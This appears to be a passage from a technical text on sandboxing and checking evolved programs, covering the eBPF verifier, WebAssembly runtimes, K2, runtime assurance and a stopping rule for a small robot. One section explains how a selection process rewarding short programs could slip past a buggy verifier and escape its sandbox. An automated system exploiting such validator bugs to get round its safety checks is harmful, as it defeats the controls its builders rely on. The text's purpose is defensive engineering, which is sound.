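Pike tested Zyme on only four of the ten digits, so guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. Each of four runs started from 50 copies of a handwritten program. On images not used for selection, the average accuracy after 50 generations had reached about 50% in the better populations, and some individual programs had reached 65%. Two populations got stuck at 35% to 40%. Pike compared the evolved programs with the starting program, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from Zyme's unusual design.

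Closure alone did not make Zyme easy to evolve. In several trials described on the project page, only about 3% of early mutants still produced output in the correct format. In later generations, up to 60% did. The programs had apparently become more tolerant of mutation, although Zyme's instruction set had stayed the same.

### Evolving Java bytecode

In *Genetic Programming in the Wild*, Orlov and Sipper (2009) evolved ordinary Java bytecode, which lacks closure, and restricted variation instead of changing the language.

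Java bytecode does its calculations on a stack of temporary values, each with a type, such as integer or object. The Java virtual machine rejects a program that takes a value from an empty stack or uses one of the wrong type. Orlov and Sipper's recombination therefore replaces a piece of one program with a piece of another only if three conditions hold:

- The new piece takes compatible types from the stack and leaves compatible types on it.
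- Every variable has a value of the right type before the program reads it.
- No jump leads into the replaced piece from outside or out of the new piece to somewhere else.

One example is a program that computes factorials by calling itself. Replacing the call with an instruction that reads a variable works because both leave one integer on the stack. Replacing the multiplication with a call fails. Both instructions take two values from the stack and leave one, but the call needs an object where the stack holds an integer.

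Orlov and Sipper found that recombining programs without these restrictions, and leaving the virtual machine to reject the bad ones, was at least ten times slower. To test the restricted version, they started with 500 copies of a deliberately poor program and selected programs by how well they approximated $x^4 + x^3 + x^2 + x$. Every run found a perfect solution. Their later *Flight of the FINCH through the Java Wilderness* extends the method to problems such as image classification and tic-tac-toe.

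The restrictions keep programs valid, but a valid program can still loop forever or fail while running. Java bytecode can also call library functions that open files or network connections, if those functions are available. Orlov and Sipper therefore say that evolved programs still need a sandbox.

### WebAssembly

A builder who doesn't want to write an interpreter can use WebAssembly, a bytecode format that runs both inside and outside web browsers. A WebAssembly program, called a module, has its own block of memory and a list of imports, the functions it needs from the host program that runs it. Ferrous Systems explains that there are no default imports. A module can only compute, use its own memory and call the functions that the host program supplies. For the example robot, these could be the same three host functions.

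According to the documentation for Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, a module also cannot reach the memory that records where each function should return. Overwriting these records is a common way to take over a machine-code program. WebAssembly's *Security* page similarly states that applications cannot leave the sandbox except through appropriate interfaces.

WASI is a standard set of interfaces for files, clocks and other system resources. Its *Security* page explains that a WASI module starts with no access to the outside world, whereas a program on Linux or Windows inherits its user's permissions. Such inherited permissions let Ouroboros leave files on its operator's desktop.

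The builder still has to choose the imports and set the limits. The sandbox mode of zwasm, another runtime, denies all system access and allows 256 megabytes of memory and one billion instructions, which would take the example robot almost 28 hours at its top execution speed. WebAssembly also lacks closure, because a runtime rejects malformed modules before running them. Random changes to the bytes would waste many candidates, so variation has to follow the format's rules, as it does in Orlov and Sipper's system.

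### DarwinNet

*DarwinNet* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes using WebAssembly for computer networks that rewrite their own protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data. The bottom layer is fixed and includes the standard internet protocols and cryptographic checks. Above it, a WebAssembly sandbox runs the protocols that can change. A language model in the top layer writes new ones when the network performs badly or its users' needs change.

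Before two machines adopt a new protocol, they exchange its fingerprint, verify signatures and test it in the sandbox. Xu and Li also describe a check of the bytecode before it runs, and a rule in the fixed layer that returns the network to a known safe version if a protocol exceeds its traffic or resource limits. The design is close to that of the example robot, with a language model as the source of variation.

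Their experiments are simulations of something narrower. The simulation generated protocol failures at a rate of

$$\lambda(t) = \alpha\beta t^{\beta-1},$$

where $t$ is time, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\beta$ determines whether failures become rarer. Xu and Li set $\beta$ to 0.6. With that value, the failure rate falls by 60% every time $t$ grows tenfold, whether or not any protocol improves. Each failure triggered a slow step that stood for the language model, and in between the simulated network ran at full speed. The share of exchanges that did not need the language model approached 100% within 200 cycles. After an artificial disturbance at cycle 1,000, it recovered within a few dozen cycles.

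Xu and Li interpret the falling failure rate as evidence that the system learns, but they built the decline into the simulation. They conclude that the sandbox provides security, but report no tests of the sandbox, the bytecode check, the resource limits or the return to a safe version. They also do not list the functions that a new protocol may import, so readers cannot tell what a badly evolved protocol could do to the network.

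## Checking evolved programs before they run

The example robot's interpreter forces an address into range each time a program uses one. A validator can instead check the program before it runs and reject it if any address could be out of range. An accepted program needs no address checks while it runs, and the device can translate it into machine code for speed. But the validator has to predict what the program will do with every possible input, which is much harder than checking each address when it is used.

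### Why validators reject safe programs

A validator is *sound* if it never accepts a program that breaks its rules. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a validator that rejects every program is sound. For most languages, no validator can be sound and also accept every safe program.

Under Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no checker can correctly answer a question about behavior for every program in a Turing-complete language, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program writes outside its own memory. We could then take any computation that stays within its memory and add a final instruction that writes outside it. The new program would write outside its memory if and only if the computation finished, so the checker could tell which computations finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do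 this for all computations. A validator that always gives an answer is therefore wrong about some programs, and if it is sound, its only errors are rejections of safe ones.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the example robot, because a program with 16 bytes of memory has a finite number of states. But 16 bytes have $2^{128}$ possible contents, far too many to check one by one. A validator for the robot would therefore still need shortcuts, which reject some safe programs.

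### The eBPF verifier

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has full control of the machine. It includes a validator of this kind, called the verifier, which checks programs written in eBPF. This bytecode lets users add small programs to the kernel, for example to filter or redirect network packets. Every packet sent to Facebook passes through eBPF software, according to *Synthesizing Safe and Efficient Kernel Extensions for Packet Processing* (Xu, Wong and colleagues, 2021). An eBPF program has eleven 64-bit registers, 512 bytes of stack memory and access to more than 100 host functions, called helper functions in Linux. Once the verifier accepts a program, the kernel runs it without further safety checks, usually as machine code.

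According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier checks a program in two steps. It first maps the program's jumps and rejects programs with unreachable instructions or loops. (Current kernels accept a loop if the verifier can establish that it ends.) The verifier then simulates every path from the first instruction, using descriptions of the possible values instead of actual values.

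Each register's description includes a type. At the start, register 1 holds the address of the program's input, so its type is pointer. A copy of a pointer is also a pointer, but the sum of two pointers is a number, which the program may not use as an address. The program also may not read a register that has not been given a value. When the program calls a helper function, the verifier checks that every argument has the type the function requires.

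When a register holds a number, the verifier records what it can establish about the value. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes five such records. Four are ranges, which treat the register as a signed or unsigned number of 64 or 32 bits. The fifth marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown.

Suppose that a table has 64 entries of one byte each, and a program uses a byte from a network packet to choose an entry:

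```
r1 = byte from packet     ; 0 to 255
r2 = start of table
r2 = r2 + r1              ; start of table, plus 0 to 255
r0 = byte at r2           ; rejected
```

The verifier can determine only the packet byte's size, so it records a range of 0 to 255 and eight unknown bits, `xxxxxxxx`. The table's entries are at offsets 0 to 63. Because the program could read at offset 255, which is 192 bytes past the last entry, the verifier rejects it, even if that byte never exceeds 63 in real packets.

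Now add a mask after the first line:

```
r1 = r1 AND 63            ; 0 to 63
```

This keeps only the lowest six bits, just as `n AND 15` keeps the lowest four in the robot's interpreter. The verifier now records `00xxxxxx`. The largest number that fits this pattern is 63, so the verifier lowers the top of the range to 63. A one-byte read at offset 63 is inside the table, so the verifier accepts the program.

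Testing `r1` and skipping the lookup whenever it is greater than 63 would also work, because the verifier follows both branches and lowers the maximum to 63 on the branch with the lookup. If the packet byte is 200, the mask turns it into 8 and the program reads that entry, whereas with the test the program reads nothing.

A mutation that flips one bit of the mask could turn 63 into 127, and the verifier would reject the program. A different flip could turn 63 into 31, which the verifier would accept even though the program could then reach only half of the table.

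Following every path can take a long time, because each branch can double the number of paths, and 20 branches in a row can produce over a million. The verifier stops following a path when it reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, accepted state already covers. Since version 5.2, Linux has also rejected any program that requires the verifier to examine more than one million instructions. Xu and colleagues note that this limit still excludes many programs of fewer than 4,096 instructions.

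### Wrong rejections and incomplete guarantees

eBPF isn't Turing-complete, so Rice's theorem is not the main reason why Linux rejects safe programs. Xu and colleagues found exact procedures for deciding the main safety rules, including those for jumps, memory bounds and alignment. They use a solver, a general program for logic problems, which would be too slow and too large for the kernel. Linux uses faster approximations.

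Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of what these approximations miss. A program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer, one after the other. If the first takes $u$ bytes, the second starts at byte $u$ and may take up to $800 - u$ bytes, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest:

$$u + (800 - u) = 800.$$

The verifier tracks a range for each register but not the relations between registers. It assigns the range 0 to 800 to both $u$ and $800 - u$, so it calculates that the second record could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

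In one proposed remedy, a solver outside the kernel writes a proof that the access is safe, and the kernel only has to check the proof. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Research systems of this kind have enabled the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

Other wrong rejections come from mistakes in the verifier. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe a register whose bits show that it holds exactly 15, while its recorded range is 0 to 15. At a branch for values up to 10, an older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it followed a branch that no real run could take. This gave the register a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. The verifier then discarded what it had recorded about the register and could reject the program because of code that never runs. In one incident, the kernel rejected valid programs from Cilium,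 a networking tool, after a machine restarted, and a whole cluster lost its network connection. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a check that detects such contradictions and drops the impossible branch, which adds an average of 1.48% to the verifier's work.

A program that the verifier accepts may still be faulty. *Heimdall* (2026) lists nine classes of bug that get past the verifier. In one, a program calls a helper function to fill a buffer, then uses the buffer without checking whether the call succeeded. The verifier checks that the helper may access the buffer, but not that the program handles a failed call. Checks on memory and jumps also can't prevent a program from driving a robot into a wall.

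### K2

K2, a system from compiler research described by Xu and colleagues, is an automated search that has to satisfy the eBPF verifier. It starts with a working program and looks for a shorter or faster one that produces exactly the same outputs. The search uses Markov chains, each of which holds one program at a time rather than a population. At each step, a chain proposes a changed version and either moves to it or keeps the current program. K2 runs several chains in parallel with different settings and returns the best programs they find.

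Many ordinary improvements break the verifier's rules. Two neighboring one-byte writes can usually become a single two-byte write, for instance, but the verifier rejects this on the stack if the address is odd. K2 therefore considers safety at every step of the search. It proposes changes with six rules, which it picks at random:

1. Replace an instruction, including both its operation and its operands.
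2. Replace one operand of an instruction.
3. Replace an instruction with one that does nothing.
4. In an instruction that reads or writes memory, change the number of bytes and the value or register involved, but keep the address.
5. In an instruction that reads or writes memory, change only the number of bytes.
6. Replace up to two neighboring instructions at once.

The rules overlap, since a general replacement can also produce an instruction that does nothing. A separate rule makes this useful change more frequent. Xu and colleagues added the last three rules for eBPF, and turning off any one of them made the best programs up to 12% worse.

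K2 also never proposes some kinds of unsafe program. The jumps in its candidates only go forward and always land inside the program, so every candidate ends. Orlov and Sipper likewise restricted recombination to avoid producing unsafe programs.

Each candidate $p$ receives a cost, and lower is better:

$$f(p) = \alpha\,\mathrm{err}(p) + \beta\,\mathrm{perf}(p) + \gamma\,\mathrm{safe}(p),$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights that differ between chains. The error term measures how far the candidate's outputs are from those of the original program $s$:

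$$\mathrm{err}(p) = c\sum_{t \in T} \mathrm{diff}\big(p(t), s(t)\big) + u\,n.$$

$T$ is a set of test inputs, $c$ is a weight, and diff is either the number of bits that differ or the numerical difference. The value of $u$ is 0 if a solver has proved that the two programs always agree, and 1 otherwise. Depending on the chain, $n$ is the number of failed tests or the number of passed tests. Counting passed tests ensures that a program that passes every test but isn't equivalent still has a cost above zero.

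The performance term is either the number of extra instructions or an estimate of the extra running time, based on the average time each kind of instruction takes. K2 estimates the time because the verifier would reject most candidates before the kernel could run them. The safety term is zero for a safe program and a very large number for an unsafe one. Xu and colleagues chose not to discard unsafe candidates outright because the search may have to pass through one to reach a better program. K2 tests candidates in its own interpreter, where unsafe ones do no harm.

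A candidate with a lower cost normally replaces the current program. One with a higher cost sometimes does too. If every change is as likely as its reverse, the probability of moving is

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-k\,(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{current}})}\right),$$

where $k$ sets how strict the search is. With $k = 1$, K2 would accept a candidate that costs 1 more about 37% of the time, and one that costs 10 more about once in 22,000 tries. This lets the search leave a program that no single change can improve.

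K2 first runs each candidate on the test inputs, because this is fast. It calls the solver only for candidates that pass every test, to check whether they match the original on all inputs. If a candidate doesn't match, the solver returns a counterexample, an input on which the two programs differ, and K2 adds it to the tests. The solver also looks for inputs that make a candidate break a safety rule, such as one that makes a lookup find nothing and leaves the program with an invalid address. K2 adds these inputs to the tests too, so it can later eliminate similar candidates without calling the solver. The kernel's own error messages are less helpful because they mark where verification stopped, and *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) reports that this can be far from the cause.

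Even so, solving these logic problems would have been too slow without several shortcuts, such as checking short stretches of a program separately. For one program of 94 instructions, the shortcuts cut an equivalence check from more than 24 hours to 7 milliseconds.

K2's safety rules imitate the verifier's but are separate code, and Xu and colleagues added some of them only after the kernel had refused a program. K2 therefore finishes by loading its best programs into the kernel and removing any that the verifier rejects. In the experiments, the kernel accepted all 38 programs that the team loaded, though it could still reject others. Loading a program is the only sure test because, as Solleza, Adam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!*, the verifier has no written specification, so any outside model of it is approximate.

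Xu and colleagues ran K2 on 19 programs from the Linux kernel, Facebook, Cilium and an academic project. K2's versions were 6% to 26% smaller than the best output of Clang, a standard compiler, averaging 14% smaller. K2 sometimes found its smallest version within seconds, but it took about 46 hours and 10 million steps to cut the largest program from 1,771 instructions to 1,607.

The team also measured how long packets took to pass through a machine running the programs. K2's versions reduced this latency by 1.36% to 55.03%, depending on the program and the traffic. The largest reduction is a little misleading, because it occurred at a load slightly above what Clang's version could handle, where packets were piling up. At light loads the reductions were 4% to 12%. Throughput per processor core rose by at most 4.75%.

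These results are good evidence that a search can produce programs that pass a strict validator. They don't show that a search can find new behavior under such a validator, because K2 always started with a program the verifier accepted and had to preserve that program's behavior.

### EPSO

K2 starts a new random search for every program. *EPSO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does most of the searching in advance and stores the results as rewrite rules. It splits sample programs into short pieces that each calculate the contents of one register or part of memory. For each piece, it tries replacements of one instruction, then two, and so on until it finds a valid one.

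Trying every sequence would take too long, so EPSO abandons those that cannot succeed, such as one with only two instructions left when three registers still have the wrong contents. If a replacement matches the original on the test inputs, EPSO checks that it is safe and then tries to prove that the two are equivalent. It stores the replacements that pass both checks and later applies them wherever the same pattern occurs.

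Zhu and colleagues collected 795 rules this way. EPSO's programs were 24% smaller than Clang's on average, and 69% smaller in the best case. EPSO beat K2 on every program in the comparison, and the verifier accepted all of EPSO's output. An evolutionary search could use a library of such rules as its variation step and would waste far fewer candidates. But the rules preserve what a program does, so the search would need other kinds of change to find new behavior.

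### Errors in validators and runtimes

A validator is part of the trusted base, as are the helper functions and the compiler that turns accepted bytecode into machine code. If the validator wrongly accepts a program, the kernel runs it with nothing left to stop a bad memory access.

*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 2,766 defects in eBPF and its tools from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 1,851 were in the runtime, which includes the helper functions and the data that programs share. Another 520 were in the verifier and 222 were in the compiler. Most of the records are repairs to kernel code, so the figures show where developers fixed faults, many of which may never have let a program escape.

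Several recent errors caused the verifier to record wrong information about register values. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026), the verifier sometimes combined a new range with one left over from the register's previous contents, instead of replacing the old one. The resulting range could be narrower than the real one. In the table example, an error like this could make the verifier record a range of 0 to 63 for a register that can hold anything from 0 to 255, and then accept the lookup without the mask. OSV's *CVE-2026-53092* describes a related error, in which the verifier recorded the wrong difference between two linked registers.

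Another error affected the shortcut for skipping paths. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43009* describes how the verifier could wrongly treat an unchecked path as equivalent to one it had already checked, and so accept an unsafe program.

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the proof checker of one of the research systems that let the kernel accept more safe programs. The checker accepted some kinds of proof step without examining them, and these made up 7.2% of the steps in one set of real proofs. It also had a rule that is true of ordinary integers but false in a computer's fixed-size arithmetic, where a large product can wrap around and become negative (in signed eight-bit arithmetic, 64 times 2 is −128). A false rule like this can lead the checker to accept a proof of a false statement. The proof system was meant to reduce wrong rejections, but it added about 5,000 lines of trusted code, and errors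 in that code could make the kernel accept unsafe programs.

WebAssembly runtimes have similar problems. On April 9, 2026, Wasmtime's developers released fixes for 12 security problems, two of them critical (Crichton, 2026, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09*). In one of the critical problems, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026), a Wasmtime compiler could produce code for 64-bit ARM processors that checked one address and then used another. The example robot would have the same fault if its interpreter calculated `n AND 15` and then wrote to `memory[n]`. The other critical problem, in a second compiler, could also let a module reach memory outside its sandbox. The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the team had used new language-model tools over three weeks to find a significant set of vulnerabilities.

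### How a search can find these errors by accident

An attacker looks for such errors deliberately. An evolutionary search may come across them just by trying enough programs. Suppose that one candidate in ten million triggers an error in the validator. K2 took 10,251,406 steps to find its smallest version of the largest program. If a search submitted that many independent candidates to the validator, the chance of triggering the error at least once would be

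$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{10{,}251{,}406} \approx 0.64.$$

Selection can make this more likely. Suppose a search rewards short programs and its test packets never contain a number above 63. Removing the mask from the table program then saves an instruction and changes no test result. Mutation will produce the shorter program repeatedly, and only the verifier keeps it out. If an error in the verifier lets one version through, that version scores better than its parent and leaves more offspring. Selection favored a similar accident in Spork Factory, where a successful program relied on a byte beyond its genome.

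Many candidates that trigger an error will crash or behave badly, and selection will discard them, but only after they have run. If a stray write has already set the robot's stopping distance to zero, discarding the program doesn't restore the original value.

Fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of random inputs, provides some evidence. Syzkaller, a widely used fuzzer for Linux, randomly changes its inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the kernel's code, which is close to an evolutionary search with code coverage as the score. Reports from the automated service that runs Syzkaller account for 130 of the defects that Chen and colleagues collected, so undirected search does find real errors.

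Fuzzing seems to find some kinds of bugs much more easily than others. Chen and colleagues ran Syzkaller on an older kernel for 72 hours. It reached code in the verifier, the compiler and the runtime, but the programs exercised a narrow range of behavior. Most of the bugs it found were a few kinds of runtime failure. A search that rewards passing the verifier might get deeper into the verifier's logic, since more of its candidates would be nearly acceptable, but this experiment didn't test that.

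### Proving the fixed code correct

A builder can reduce this risk by proving that the interpreter and the validator have no such errors. This is practical on small devices. *Femto-Containers* (2022) describes a system that runs small programs on microcontrollers using a version of eBPF called rBPF. Its interpreter and validator total only 500 lines of C. An interpreter can check each memory access as it happens, so the validator doesn't need the range tracking that makes the Linux verifier complicated.

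The team used Coq, which checks mathematical proofs, to prove memory and fault isolation, meaning that a program cannot reach memory it has no permission to use and that its failure does not spread to the rest of the system. They wrote one model of the code that suited the proof and another that was close to C, and proved the two equivalent. They then proved isolation for the first model and used an automatic translator to generate the C code from the second. The proofs for the resulting runtime, CertFC, cover the interpreter and the validator, so a builder still has to trust the C compiler, the processor and the host functions.

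Nobody has done the same for the whole Linux verifier. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) attributes this to the verifier's many features and to how much its code changes with every release. But the Agni project has proved that the verifier's range calculations for arithmetic and jumps are sound in versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1.

Those proofs did not rule out the contradictory records that caused the Cilium incident. Agni's definition of soundness requires the verifier's records to include every value that could occur. No value can occur on a branch that can never run, so any record there satisfies the definition. The range error reported in August 2026 was in the handling of memory reads, while Agni covers only arithmetic and jump calculations.

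Cai and colleagues replaced a smaller component, the proof checker in which they had found 13 bugs. Their new checker, Keel, comes with a proof that it accepts only valid proofs, makes no memory errors, and uses time and memory in proportion to the size of its input. It was 1.3 times as fast as the old checker, and it didn't crash, hang or leak memory on 64 million randomly altered proofs. The guarantee assumes that the verifier gives Keel the right statement to check. It also assumes that the team's mathematical descriptions of C and of the kernel functions Keel calls are accurate, and that the C compiler and the tool that prints the C code work correctly.

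The two proofs that connect Keel's C code to its mathematical model are about 65,000 lines long. Language models helped write them, and the proof checker Lean verified every step. The example robot's interpreter is about 20 lines long and would need a much shorter proof. But a proof that `STORE` writes only to the program's 16 bytes would not cover `request_left`, which runs as ordinary firmware and can write anywhere in the robot's memory.

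## Safety code between the evolved program and the motors

The example robot can still drive into a wall even if the interpreter and validator are both correct. A program that contains only `LEFT 100` and `RIGHT 100` accesses no memory and finishes well within its budget, so it passes every check on the bytecode. Whether it does harm depends on what is in front of the robot when it runs. Only code that sits between the request and the motor, with access to the current distance reading, can check for this.

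### Three conditions from computer security

In 1972 the US Air Force had a related problem. It wanted people with different security clearances to write and run programs on the same computer, and any of those programs might try to read secret files. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every access to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It had to meet three conditions:

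1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It always runs, whichever program makes the access.
3. It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

On the example robot, the first condition covers the safety code's data as well as the code itself. A host function that saved settings, including the stopping distance, would violate the condition.

The second condition requires every motor request to pass through the safety code. A `LEFT` function that set the voltage directly would violate it, as would a host function that started a factory test of the wheels. Anderson added that if the mechanism is suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the first and third conditions themselves. This applies to the robot's host functions.

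The third condition exists because failed attacks prove little. The Air Force had used "tiger teams" to try to break into its systems, and Anderson thought that when such a team fails, the security of the system is unknown. Similarly, if a search runs a million programs without a collision, the robot's builder still knows little about whether another program could cause one.

Anderson's example of a system that failed all three conditions was the Honeywell HIS 635 computer. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory area. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that protection switched off. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism did not help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to check, and several teams had already broken into it.

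A reference monitor can check file access against a fixed list because permission to read a file doesn't depend on physical conditions. The safety of a motor command can depend on the robot's position. For example, `LEFT 100` is harmless three metres from a wall but harmful at ten centimetres. Control engineers have a method for handling such commands.

### The Simplex architecture

In 2001 Lui Sha published a paper on the *Simplex architecture*, which lets a machine use an unverified controller. In a 2008 University of Illinois dissertation, Crenshaw describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

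Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose we have a fast sorting program that we can't verify and a slow one that we can. A small piece of verified code lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in one pass that they are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that this would hold even if a person did the sorting by hand. An evolved program could take the place of the fast program.

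Motor commands are harder, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state that the command would lead to. On the example robot, this works as follows:

1. The evolved program requests two wheel speeds.
2. The monitor calculates how fast the robot will be going, and how far it will be from the nearest obstacle, if the motors obey.
3. If the robot could still stop in time from there, the monitor passes the request on, however pointless it may look.
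4. If not, the monitor discards the request, and a *fallback controller*, a simple controller that the builder trusts, applies the brakes.
5. When there is enough room again, the monitor returns control to the evolved program.

The Boeing 777 is Sha's real-world example. Its normal flight controller is complex and new to the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

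Braking is a good fallback for a robot on a flat floor, but not for every machine. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested Simplex on a four-wheeled rover and on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright. The pole falls if the motor stops, so the pendulum's fallback is a second balancing controller. The monitor has to switch to it while the pole is still close enough to upright for that controller to recover. They calculated this region with a method that never overestimates it, so any error makes the monitor switch too early rather than too late. For the rover, the equations would be too complicated, so they used a simpler envelope of limits.

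In both cases the fallback prevented failures caused by the main controller, which was a trained neural network rather than an evolved program. Nesti and colleagues also warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable. A common remedy is to leave a gap between the two switching points. For example, the fallback could take control 18 centimetres from a wall and give it back at 25.

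Ordinary Simplex requires proof in advance that the fallback controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace this requirement. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. By this logic, evolution could produce the fallback controller too, as long as it could not change the checking code.

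### Runtime assurance in aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. A system called Auto GCAS then calculated that a crash was imminent, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

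*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce *runtime assurance*, the broader family of methods that includes Simplex. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers the use of runtime assurance in aircraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases its safety layer for machines with learned components on Simplex.

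A runtime assurance system doesn't depend on how the main controller works, whether that controller is a pilot, a neural network or anything else. Hobbs and colleagues emphasize that engineers therefore don't need to repeat the verification when the main controller changes. This is very useful for evolution, because one verified safety layer can cover every controller in a search. A search with 50 programs per generation and 1,000 generations produces 50,000 of them.

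Evolution also makes the safety layer intervene unusually often. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to some existing confidence in the main controller, not replace it. Trained pilots rarely fly at the ground, but a random program from an early generation may drive at the nearest wall every time it runs. If the safety layer fails once in 10,000 interventions and each of the 50,000 programs triggers one intervention, the builder should expect five collisions.

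Their tutorial distinguishes the *constraint set*, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the *safe set*, which contains only the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules forever. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can't stop in time. The safety code has to keep the robot in the safe set, so the builder needs to know how much distance the robot needs to stop.

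### The stopping rule

Suppose the example robot has a top speed of 0.5 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. Braking starts after a delay of 0.1 seconds, because the distance reading is slightly old, the safety code has to run and the motors take time to respond.

During the delay $\tau$, the robot travels $v\tau$ at its current speed $v$. Braking at a constant rate $a$ then takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/2a$. The total stopping distance is

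$$s = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 0.5 \times 0.1 + \frac{0.5^2}{2 \times 1} = 0.175 \text{ metres}.$$

The rule used so far, to stop when anything is within 10 centimetres, therefore fails at top speed. It works for the earlier programs, which requested 60% of top speed and so needed only 7.5 centimetres to stop. But flipping one bit changes 60 to 124, which the firmware limits to 100. If this happens to both wheel requests, the robot travels 5 of the 10 centimetres before it starts to brake and hits the wall at 0.39 metres per second.

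A better rule limits the speed according to the distance $d$. Setting $s = d$ and solving for $v$ gives the highest safe speed:

$$v_{\max} = -a\tau + \sqrt{a^2\tau^2 + 2ad}.$$

At 10 centimetres this is 0.36 metres per second, and at 5 centimetres it is 0.23. At 17.5 centimetres or more, the robot can go at full speed.

The safety code can now reduce a request to the limit instead of replacing it with an emergency stop. Hobbs and colleagues state the general aim that the command sent to the motors should be as close to the requested one as safety allows. The robot can always slow down fast enough to follow the limit, which takes a deceleration of 0.83 metres per second squared at top speed and less at lower speeds.

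The whole rule fits in a few lines:

```
d = distance ahead - 2 cm                ; margin for sensor error
if d < 0 or the reading is old: d = 0
limit = highest safe speed for d         ; from a stored table
forward = (left + right) / 2             ; forward speed requested
if forward > limit:
    subtract (forward - limit) from left and right
if forward < 0:                          ; no sensor at the back
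    subtract forward from left and right
send left and right to the motor circuit
```

Subtracting the same amount from both wheel speeds changes the robot's forward speed but not how fast it turns. The original program, which turns on the spot near a wall, behaves as before. Because of the last condition, a program that requests -60 for both wheels now stands still instead of backing into the wall.

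This code is small enough to meet Anderson's third condition. If the distance is one byte and each request is a whole number from -100 to 100, there are $256 \times 201 \times 201$ combinations, or about 10.3 million, plus the case of an old reading. A laptop can test them all in seconds. The tests would show that the code follows the formula, but not that the formula is right for the floor. If polished tiles halve the braking rate, the stopping distance at top speed rises from 17.5 to 30 centimetres, and the robot hits the wall. The builder should measure braking on the worst floor the robot will meet, with worn tyres and a full load.

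### Hardware that keeps the layers apart

According to Sha, a Simplex system must meet two conditions besides having a correct fallback. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, and the simple part must run on time. Hardware can help meet both conditions.

Many microcontrollers have a *memory protection unit*, a circuit that checks each address against a table of permitted regions and interrupts any code that goes outside them. The firmware can set this table before it starts the interpreter, so that the interpreter can write only to the program's 16 bytes, its own working memory and the two wheel requests. If the interpreter then has a bug, such as a missing `AND 15`, the bad write halts the program instead of changing the stopping rule. But if host functions run with the protection switched off, it has the same gap as on the Honeywell computer.

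Read-only storage protects the safety code. On many chips, the builder can set configuration bits that block all writes to program memory until someone connects a programming cable. The table of safe speeds should be in this memory too. The latest distance reading changes constantly, so it has to be in writable memory and still needs the memory protection unit.

The safety code must also get processor time. If it runs only after each pass of the interpreter, a host function that waits too long delays it. A hardware timer prevents this by interrupting whatever is running, for instance every 10 milliseconds, to start the safety code. If the safety code takes half a millisecond, this reserves 5% of the processor for it, and an evolved program that loops forever can use only the other 95%.

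Larger robots have a less obvious version of this problem. Two programs on separate processor cores may still share memory and caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data. One program can then slow the other down without breaking any rule. Nesti and colleagues ran their neural networks under Linux and their safety code in a separate environment on the same chip. A *hypervisor*, a thin layer of software beneath both, divided the cache between them and reserved memory bandwidth for each. The safety side also controlled the sensors and motors. The monitor could treat a late answer from the neural network like any other fault and switch to the fallback.

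A *watchdog timer* protects the robot if the safety code stops running. It is a hardware counter that resets the chip unless software restarts the count in time. Only the safety code should restart it, and only after a complete run. If the interpreter restarted it, the robot could keep driving with its safety code frozen. The motor circuit also has to switch the motors off during a reset, since a restarting chip can't send a stop command.

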